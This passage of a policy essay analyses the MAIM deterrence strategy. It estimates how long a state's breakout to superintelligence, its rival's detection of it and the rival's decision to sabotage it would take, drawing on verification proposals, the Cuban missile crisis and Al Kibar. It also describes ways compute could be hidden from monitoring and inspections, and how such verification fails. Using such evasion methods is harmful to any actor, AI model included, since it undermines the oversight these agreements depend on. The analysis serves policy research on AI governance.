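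This evidence supports a breakout lasting between several months and a couple of years better than one lasting a few weeks. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and algorithms together) would triple by 2029. That would still be far less than a fiftyfold speed-up. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Neither forecast covers how long a recursion would last, and none of the evidence rules out a few weeks.

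### From superintelligence to military power

Superintelligence alone doesn't complete a breakout, so B must also include the time to turn it into military power. If that takes M, then

B = Y/s + M,

where Y now covers only the progress needed to reach superintelligence.

Estimates of M are hardly more than opinions. Hendrycks and Khoja think sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might let a state develop new weapons quickly. Mazarr expects many advantages to take years, because discoveries would have to be validated and products manufactured. Barnett and Scher list converting an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the hard challenges for an American national project, but do not say how the project would do it.

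M probably varies a lot between weapons. A cyberweapon is software, so the faster state could use it soon after the AI writes it. A missile defence that stops every missile would need many new sensors and interceptors, and a system for finding submarines would need equipment at sea. If a decisive advantage depends on neutralising the slower state's nuclear forces and cyberattacks can't do this, M might be longer than the recursion.

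That doesn't necessarily give the slower state longer to act. Suppose superintelligence takes six months and the weapons take another year, so that B is 18 months. If the faster state can copy the finished system to hidden sites and defend them, the slower state still has only about six months. It has longer only if sabotage can still prevent the advantage after that, perhaps by destroying the weapons factories or the data centres that the AI needs to run at a useful scale. The slower state would then be attacking much of the faster state's defence industry rather than a research project, which would look much more like war.

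A long M helps the slower state in another way. The slower state's nuclear forces still work until the new weapons are ready, so it can threaten punishment. The faster state might have superintelligence for a year without being safe from retaliation, although the slower state would have to be willing to threaten nuclear war over weapons that didn't yet exist.

### Starting the clock earlier

The slower state can gain time by drawing its red line further from superintelligence. Research that would take a year at the ordinary pace still takes about a year if it falls between the red line and the start of a recursion, or six months if AI has already doubled the pace of research. The same research takes only a week during a recursion that speeds research up fiftyfold. The slower state therefore gains far more time by placing the red line before automated research than by defining the recursion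 more strictly.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept earlier red lines as a fallback if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line. They say the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM proposes could support earlier lines "with wider safety margins". Abecassis would start with earlier lines, and the draft agreement he and his MIRI colleagues published in November 2025 shows what they might look like.

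Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training by the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

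These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. They also want to stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research. Once such an AI existed, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

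A limit on computing power would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would, after five years, match one that had once taken 243 times as much computing power. Sudden advances could weaken the limit faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that the limit would hardly matter. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, but exempts safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars.

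Even so, the breakout could be short. Monitored data centres would keep their chips, and a government that left the agreement could put them to work at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave too little time to intervene. They estimate that if countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to build what it required. They chose the more permissive version so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning. If chip production continued at its recent rate, the stock available to a defector would also grow about elevenfold in two years, which would shorten the breakout even without better algorithms.

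Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments might abuse their powers over data centres and researchers, although they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The restrictions might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a halt, so they also propose building up to it in stages.

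A slower state that couldn't get an agreement might still adopt one of the limits as its own red line. But a threat to sabotage any training run above 10^24 FLOP wouldn't be credible, because developers in both the United States and China have already passed that level and nobody treated it as the start of a dash. A credible unilateral limit would have to be above what rivals have already done and below what a recursion needs, and that range narrows each time a rival trains a larger model.

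## Estimating how long detection would take

A red line is useful only if the slower state can tell when the faster state has crossed it. The slower state might detect a dash by noticing a new data centre, a change in what an existing data centre does, or a sudden improvement in the faster state's AI. Satellites could reveal a new data centre months before a dash begins, but they may show nothing if the faster state uses buildings it already has.

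### New data centres

A large AI data centre is hard to hide while it is being built. Scher and colleagues point out that one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines to industrial plants with similar power needs. The chips also give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power a site uses.

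*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside. An automated classifier cited there found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is only one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

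Building a data centre takes longer than spotting one. Commercial satellites photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day. xAI says its Colossus cluster in Memphis, one of the fastest large projects, took 122 days to build in 2024, even though it went into an existing factory. A slower state that watches the likely sites should therefore notice a new data centre before it runs anything. If the construction alone persuades that state's leaders that a dash is coming, D is negative. Often it won't, because a company that only wants more customers would build the same kind of data centre.

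Chip purchases come earlier still, but they are harder to follow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Covert purchases can take years to surface. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Intelligence services may have known about the shipments sooner.

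A state could try to hide a data centre in several ways. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect inspectors to struggle with underwater sites, very tight security, and training spread over many small clusters. A covert site might also run without grid power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s but can't rule it out.

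The closest thing to a published detection time comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how China might cheat on an AI agreement with the United States. A reader quotes the estimate in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The project's staff disagreed about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain.

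So a hidden project of that size might go a year without being exposed, although some leaders would act before the evidence was unambiguous. It would also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes the same work, reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A breakout that takes months would need far more computing power, which the faster state has only in the large data centres its rivals already know about.

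### A change of use inside an existing data centre

Handing research over to AI systems need not change how a data centre looks from outside. The chips, power lines and cooling equipment stay where they are, and machines that were already running near full load continue to do so. In an intelligence recursion, many copies of a model would run experiments and write code, which could use the chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions.

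*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that governments would need to know what a data centre's computations were for in order to verify an agreement. Measurements from inside the data centre would not be enough if they showed only how much computing power went into training a model, or how the work was divided between training models and running them.

The Chinese army has already moved some of its computing in a way that leaves little trace. WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, reports that the army's logistics force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time from a commercial provider. The chips stay in a domestic data centre and the military work arrives as ordinary computing jobs, so there is no chip shipment to detect.

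A larger dash might affect people outside the company. If the faster state took chips away from paying customers, those customers would see slower service or higher prices. The company might stop releasing its best models, or stop publishing figures on the share of its research done by AI. It might also send researchers home or tighten security. But a company might do any of these things to save money or protect trade secrets, so the slower state would still want to intercept the developers' communications or hear from somebody inside.

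Insiders could expose a secret dash. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why secrecy might fail, including that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway and that a leak becomes more likely as more people know and as what they know becomes more important. However, a recursion by definition needs few human researchers, so the faster state could keep the secret among a much smaller group than an ordinary project of the same size would involve.

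An informant who is already in place could report a change within days, but recruiting one can take years. AI may make recruitment harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their informants. It also predicts that AI will flood analysts with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more valuable.

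Nobody has published a measurement of how long it takes to detect a change of use. If the slower state already has good sources inside the project, a few weeks to a couple of months seems plausible. Without them, it might not find out until the breakout is over.

### Arnold's objection and the DeepSeek surprise

Outsiders can test a new model within hours of its release, but during a dash the developer would keep its best models to itself. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that the American and Chinese governments and their companies have little incentive to disclose their progress. The true state of the competition is therefore rarely visible until some event exposes it.

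In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold uses this problem to argue more broadly against MAIM. He thinks its proponents rely too heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centres. A new algorithm or architecture, or a way to learn more from less data, could matter just as much and would be far harder to detect. He also expects progress to come in spurts that espionage can't keep up with. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, the transition to superintelligence would take minutes, hours or days.

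His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and had developed for much less money than comparable American models. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning. The Washington Times (2025) also reported that DeepSeek had surprised many national security officials.

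R1 is good evidence that a government can track chips and still miss progress in algorithms. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a government would notice that progress, because DeepSeek wasn't hiding it. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published the model it used to build R1, along with a technical report on the low cost of training that model. Officials who were surprised in late January had missed a public document for a month. Better analysts could have removed that delay, but only because DeepSeek had made the report public.

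Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, since the world might be no safer without it. But it doesn't shorten D, and a threat that comes too late fails regardless of what caused the poor visibility. They also argue that a recursion would last long enough for rivals to respond, but this claim is no more certain than the estimates of breakout time.

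The lag also depends on which country is being watched. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the Chinese government surveils its population closely and can require companies to cooperate. He adds that Chinese companies reveal some information by releasing open models, although a company could stop doing so when a dash began. China would probably detect an American dash sooner than the United States would detect a Chinese one. Still, at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, so China would need sources in the right place.

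### How much confidence to demand

D depends on how sure the slower state's leaders need to be, as well as on their spies. Suppose analysts start with a 5% chance that a dash is under way, then receive independent reports that are each eight times as likely if there is a dash as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by eight. The odds start at 1:19, and the first three reports raise them to 8:19, 64:19 and 512:19, or probabilities of about 30%, 77% and 96%.

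If each report takes three weeks to obtain and check, leaders who would consider acting at 30% confidence have to wait three weeks, and leaders who demand 95% have to wait nine. The nine-week wait alone would outlast a five-week breakout, but it would take up less than a third of a seven-month one.

Nine weeks is optimistic if the reports aren't independent. Two informants may have heard the same rumour, or two agencies may be relying on the same intercepted message. If the second and third reports are only twice as likely with a dash as without one, because they partly repeat the first, the probability rises to only 46% after the second and 63% after the third. Leaders who start out more sceptical will also take longer. If they start at 1%, three independent reports bring them to 84%, so they need a fourth report, at twelve weeks, to pass 95%.

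A real dash may also fail to produce a report on schedule. Suppose that in each three-week period the chance of a report is 80% if there is a dash and 10% if there isn't, which keeps the ratio at eight. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such situations, of which 50 are dashes and 950 are harmless.

| Leaders act after | Weeks | Chance of a dash | Dashes caught by then, of 50 | Harmless projects attacked, of 950 |
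|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 3 | 30% | 40 | 95 |
| 2 reports in a row | 6 | 77% | 32 | about 10 |
| 3 reports in a row | 9 | 96% | about 26 | about 1 |

Leaders who act on a single report attack more than two harmless projects for every dash they catch. If they wait for three reports, they almost never attack by mistake, but nearly half of dashes will not have produced three reports after nine weeks. A period without a report is evidence against a dash, so one such period among the first three would delay 95% confidence until week fifteen at the earliest.

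How cautious leaders should be depends on what the two mistakes would cost. Let F be the loss from attacking a harmless project and U the loss from letting a real dash succeed. If sabotage would certainly work, attacking gives the better expected result when the probability of a dash, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + U).

If a missed dash would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, leaders should act once they think there is a 10% chance that a dash is under way. Waiting until they are 95% sure makes sense only if a false alarm would be 19 times as bad as a missed dash.

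This seems to favour acting early, since the case for MAIM assumes that a missed dash would leave the loser at the winner's mercy. But a mistaken attack could be catastrophic too. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a dash, and starts a cycle of retaliation. If that could end in nuclear war, F might be as large as U. The threshold would then be 50%, and reaching it would take two reports and six weeks. Leaders may also prefer to wait for another report if they believe the point of no return is still far off.

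False alarms make the threat less effective. A faster state that expects its rival to attack harmless projects gains less by respecting the red line, because it may lose its data centres anyway. In the terms used earlier, C falls. If the slower state's intelligence were poor enough, it could push its rival into a dash no matter how often it announced its red line.

Requiring less confidence to prepare than to attack would save some time. If agencies start work on the operation at 30% confidence and leaders consider using it only at 95%, the agencies have six weeks to prepare while the remaining reports come in. A false alarm would then only waste some effort, unless the rival discovers the preparations and mistakes them for an attack.

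Even an accurate report would leave some uncertainty. IFP, an American think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thinks it is less clear how much that automation would speed up AI progress. An informant could correctly report that AI has taken over the research without knowing whether this will lead to superintelligence in weeks or only to a better coding assistant.

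### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect the diversion of nuclear material. Its *Safeguards Glossary* gives a goal of one month for enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb if the material is fresh, and three months if it is in spent fuel. The goal is a year for low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs more processing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the target probability of detecting a significant diversion as about 90%, so a system that met its goals would still miss about one in ten.

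These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, but they aren't always shorter. The IAEA estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, so a diversion could succeed before the one-month deadline for noticing it. Governments tolerate this partly because few countries without nuclear weapons hold much material in that form. AI has no equivalent of low-enriched uranium that would reliably give a year's notice, unless states agree on a limit well short of automated research.

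The goals also apply only to material that inspectors know about. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had been building for a year or more without declaring it. IAEA officials first visited in February 2003. Iran did not tell the agency about its second plant, at Fordow, until September 2009. Iran said construction had begun in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

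American officials said they had been watching Fordow for several years before Iran declared it. They saw the tunnels early, but the tunnels could have served other purposes, and the officials did not become confident that the site was an enrichment plant until 2009. Observers watching the construction of a data centre would have the same difficulty working out its purpose.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that every weapons programme involved either came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. That record is reassuring mainly because building a bomb from scratch takes years. A two-year detection lag did not ruin the response to Natanz, but it would be far too long for a six-month recursion.

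### Inspections and monitoring

If the slower state had inspectors or instruments inside the faster state's data centres, it would not have to infer from outside what the centres were being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system with several layers, in which tamper-proof cameras watch the chips and instruments measure the power they draw and the data that passes between them. The operator declares what each computation was for, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. If doubts remain, the operator must switch the chips off.

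Some of this could come from mechanisms built into the chips, but neither side might trust chips that the other had designed or modified. The system overview therefore proposes devices that tap the network cables and copy the traffic to a separate auditing environment, which would analyse it and disclose only the result, to protect the operator's secrets. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up with it. Monitoring that discloses very little would reduce the risk of confusing the two.

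None of these systems could detect a breakout that began in 2026. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., July 2025) estimated that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would first have to install special hardware and create a data centre that both sides had checked. A year later, Astral Codex Ten still described the monitoring technology as one to two years from being ready. Human sources are available sooner. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff as highly feasible within a year.

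Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Trust is harder to establish, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also don't examine the legal and commercial objections.

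A working system might detect an undeclared change of use within days, although inspectors would still have to rule out a faulty instrument or a clerical error. It would also give the slower state a much clearer warning if its rival expelled the inspectors. If an expulsion is 100 times more likely during a dash than otherwise, it would immediately raise the probability of a dash from 5% to 84%, and one ordinary report would then raise it to 98%. Leaders who require 95% would wait three weeks instead of nine.

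An expulsion may be weaker evidence than that, because states quarrel with inspectors for many reasons. Iran removed IAEA cameras in June 2022, after the agency's board censured it, but did not build a bomb that year. The warning would be clearest if states agreed in advance that ending the inspections counts as crossing the red line, since nobody would then have to guess the motive.

The faster state must first agree to be inspected. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give rivals the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this argument is circular. The slower state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it can't see the violation without the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure. He thinks the slower state could avoid this problem only by threatening broader targets, such as AI projects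 that aren't dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. Other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and they might not trust any transparency it produced.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with ordinary espionage and sabotage, which states already prepare, with inspections added later. They think states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, which mutual vulnerability could provide. They add that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its project and refused all transparency, even after milder attacks.

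This answers the objection if espionage is already good enough to make a secret dash risky. The faster state might then accept inspectors to avoid an attack based on a false alarm. But if it is confident it can finish before anyone notices, a threat gives it little reason to let them in. Abecassis's objection is therefore strongest for a recursion inside an existing data centre, where inspections would save the most time. A slower state with poor sources would have to offer something in return, such as inspections of its own data centres or a trade concession. It would also have to reach the agreement early enough to install the equipment before the dash began.

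## Estimating how long the decision to act would take

The decision delay (A) begins once the slower state's leaders take evidence of a dash seriously and ends when they give an order to act. In between, they have to agree on what the evidence means for their country, choose a response, authorise it and perhaps consult allies. In past crises, governments have taken from a few days to several months to do this.

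### From evidence to a choice

Even if officials all believe that AI has taken over a rival's research, they may disagree about whether this threatens them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring dominance. He reasons that its owner would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, which might not work. He also warns that there might be no distinct or visible moment when AGI arrives. An adviser who wanted to avoid a war could use either argument to ask for more time.

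Leaders who agree on the danger then need a response they expect to work. A cyberattack looks safer than a missile, but its results are harder to forecast. Michael Sulmeyer writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their cyber operations with confidence. If planners can't say whether an attack would stop a data centre for a day or a month, or whether it would also cut power to a hospital, leaders will probably send them back for better options.

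Whether a state has to consult its allies depends on the method. It can launch a cyberattack from home without asking anyone. A 1960 agreement would require the United States to consult Tokyo before sending bombers from its bases in Japan. China has few formal allies to consult.

### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president can order a missile strike as commander-in-chief. Presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes without asking Congress to vote first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities.

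By statute, the secretary of defense prepares military cyber operations and conducts them "when appropriately authorized" (GovInfo, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*). The secretary can notify Congress of a sensitive operation up to 48 hours after it happens (GovInfo, *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*). Covert action, in which the government hides its role, requires a formal finding by the president that it is necessary. The finding must normally be in writing before the action starts, but in an emergency the president can decide first and produce the document within 48 hours (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2018). None of these rules needs to add more than a day or two to A.

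Approval inside the executive branch has taken much longer. Under the Obama administration's process, the president had to approve cyber operations outside American networks. In August 2018, President Trump replaced that process with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive cyber operations, according to the Pentagon's general counsel, quoted by MeriTalk. Officials cited in C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) said that by the following spring, the military's Cyber Command had carried out more operations in a few months than in the previous ten years. One official said there had been fewer than two under the old process.

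Delegation clearly removed an obstacle, but these figures count operations rather than the days each one took to approve, and the new administration may also have wanted more operations. The legal website Lawfare notes that it was unclear how far NSPM-13 had reduced other departments' review of proposed operations, which can take as long as getting the president's signature. A later president can also take back delegated powers. When the Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022, Representative Mike Gallagher objected that more review by other departments would add "speed bumps", according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*.

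An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's main AI project would almost certainly go to the president anyway. In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum under which two officials can approve hacking by private companies against foreign criminal groups. According to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026), they may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum isn't about AI sabotage, but it suggests that even an administration keen to delegate keeps the most dangerous decisions at the top.

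Much less is known about China, and most of the public evidence concerns nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, the country's top military decision-making body. A US Air Force think tank concluded that Xi holds ultimate authority over a nuclear launch, according to the Washington Times (2024). When Chinese leaders have had to choose between strict control of their nuclear missiles and making them more likely to survive an attack, they have chosen control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*.

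The Chinese military's cyber force has answered directly to the commission since 2024, and the Ministry of State Security also runs hacking operations. No public rule specifies who can approve sabotage by either. If Xi decides personally, as seems likely, China could act within hours once he was convinced. But if he hesitated, or his subordinates were slow to bring him bad news, nobody could act in his place.

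### Cuba in 1962 and Al Kibar in 2007

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and his advisers first leaned towards an air strike. By 20 October he had chosen a naval blockade instead, partly because his commanders couldn't promise that bombing would destroy every missile. He announced the blockade on 22 October and signed the order the next day.

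Kennedy could decide this quickly because much of the work was already done. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against putting such weapons in Cuba, so his advisers spent little time debating whether to respond. The military had plans for both a blockade and an air strike. Kennedy informed most allies only after he had made his choice. Even so, intelligence officials told him on 20 October that the Soviets could probably already fire eight of the missiles. If the aim had been to bomb the sites before any missile was ready, four days would have been too long. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

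In the Syrian case, the decision took months. In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor of a North Korean type. Israel took them to the White House in April, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert later asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. American agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. Four years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and Bush would not attack another country unless his agencies could say that this was a weapons programme. On 13 July he told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force.

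Olmert thought diplomacy would give Syria time to finish the reactor, and he saw a Syrian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. He also had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material. His security cabinet approved an attack on 5 September, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that night. Israel stayed silent afterwards so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid retaliating without losing face, and he didn't retaliate.

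| Decision | Leaders had the evidence | They decided | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy blockades Cuba | 16 October 1962 | 20 October (order signed 23 October) | 4 to 7 days |
| Bush declines to bomb Al Kibar | April 2007 | 13 July 2007 | about 3 months |
| Israel bombs Al Kibar | March 2007 | 5 September 2007 | about 6 months |

The six months Israel took to act were longer than its decision delay, because it spent much of that time waiting for Washington or preparing the raid. After Bush refused, Israel carried out the raid in less than eight weeks.

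The Cuban missile crisis resembles an AI dash in that the other side had nuclear weapons and the time to act was short. But the evidence was a photograph that experts could interpret with confidence, and the blockade took place at sea, far from Soviet territory, whereas sabotage of a dash would hit the rival's homeland. Al Kibar raised a more similar kind of doubt. US officials knew what the building was but couldn't agree on what it was for, much as a government might confirm that AI was doing a rival's research without knowing whether superintelligence would follow. However, Syria had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was far less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be.

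Two cases can support only a rough estimate. It seems possible for leaders to decide in about a week if the evidence of a dash is clear and they have already agreed that a dash is intolerable. If they start to debate that only when the evidence arrives, three to six weeks is more likely. If they doubt that the rival's AI would be decisive, they could take three months, as Bush did, and then decide against sabotage. Unlike Olmert, they wouldn't know when their time would run out, which makes it easier to put the decision off.

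### Why leaders would hesitate

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of American retaliation might deter China from sabotage. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders couldn't be sure whether wrecking an AI project would count as sufficiently damaging, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous still. They might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

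How much risk they would accept depends on how decisive they think AI will be. Let x be the chance that the dash would end in domination, z the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and R how many times worse a nuclear war would be than domination. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war that it adds, w, satisfies

w < xz / R.

If x is 50%, z is 80% and nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination, leaders should accept up to a 20% chance of war. If they put x at only 10%, the limit falls to 4%. Advisers who disagree about x will therefore disagree about whether to attack, even if they have read the same intelligence and fear war equally.

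A low x is defensible. Delaney notes that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack on its arsenal might leave dozens of warheads usable. Leaders who trusted their arsenal to survive would have less reason to risk a war. A slower state whose AI was only slightly behind might also doubt that it was about to lose. But Delaney expects China to become much more aware of the stakes as AI advances, which would shorten the debate over whether to act or settle it before a dash began.

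Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is "beyond the pale". The slower state's leaders would have to explain to their public and to other governments why they had attacked a company that sells software. They might want to gather support first, which takes time and may warn the rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services don't wait for a national debate. These services routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, even when little is at stake, and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as the danger becomes clearer, just as nuclear deterrence came to seem normal though it would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments could then easily justify sabotage to their own citizens and to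 other countries.

The first part of this reply is more about preparation than decision. A cyber unit that has spent years planning an attack will need less time once it has an order, but its readiness doesn't oblige a president to give one. Bush had an air force that could have destroyed Al Kibar in a night, and he decided not to use it. The point about norms does bear on A, but only if the norms change before the breakout begins, because a government that is still persuading the public during a three-month breakout has started too late.

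Norms on attacking AI infrastructure may already be shifting. Stokes's report recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he considers sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. The article also notes that Iran has hit Amazon data centres with missiles, but that was during a war, so it is a weak precedent for a peacetime attack.

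China's reaction shows that the norm still has far to move. A commentary in the Global Times, a Communist Party-controlled newspaper, called talk of striking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. A newspaper commentary isn't government policy, and Beijing has an obvious interest in protecting its own data centres. But if the Chinese government took this position publicly, it would find it awkward to strike American data centres and might take longer to decide to do so.

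### The price of a gradual response

MAIM's escalation ladder gives the rival chances to back down before the worst attacks, but only if the slower state waits after each step to see whether the rival stops. If each of three steps takes three weeks, the ladder takes nine weeks, on top of the time it takes to detect the dash.

To see what the slower state gets in return, suppose it can use a covert cyberattack, an open one or a missile strike, and each takes three weeks, including the wait. The covert attack has a 30% chance of stopping the dash and a 1% chance of starting a war. Those chances are 50% and 5% for the open attack, and 80% and 20% for the missile strike. The state tries them in that order, moving on only if the last one failed and no war has begun. For simplicity, assume that whether a step works doesn't depend on whether it starts a war.

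| Plan | Stopped by week 3 | By week 6 | By week 9 | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 30% | about 65% | about 91% | about 11% |
| Open cyberattack, then missiles | 50% | about 88% | – | about 15% |
| Missiles at once | 80% | – | – | 20% |

With nine weeks left, the full ladder is the most effective and least dangerous plan. With six weeks left, the slower state would do better to skip the covert attack, because trying it first would leave too little time for the missile strike. With three weeks left, it has to choose between a covert attack that will probably fail and a strike with a one-in-five chance of war. Late detection therefore makes the response more dangerous and less likely to succeed. The invented probabilities are too favorable to the ladder in one respect, since a faster state that survives the first attack will probably repair the weakness that made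 it possible and guard against the next.

The ladder uses up less of the window if its early steps slow the dash. A covert attack that takes three weeks but delays the project by two uses up only one week. The slower state could also begin the lower steps on early warning signs, before the rival crosses the red line. It would then be attacking projects that might be harmless, but with measures less likely to start a war.

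The Cuban missile crisis is somewhat encouraging. The blockade was a low step on an escalation ladder whose higher steps were air strikes and invasion. On 28 October, twelve days after Kennedy first heard of the missiles, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Khrushchev could see American forces assembling for the higher steps, but he also got concessions, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. A covert cyberattack on a data centre would be a much weaker signal, since the victim might mistake it for a technical fault.

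### Making the decision in advance

Leaders can shorten A by settling some of the argument before a dash begins. Agreeing on what evidence would justify acting would probably help most. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that matter. At an event in early September 2026, he added that agencies should start determining what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. If officials had already agreed that an informant's report and a matching intercept would justify a cyberattack, they wouldn't have to set that standard during a crisis.

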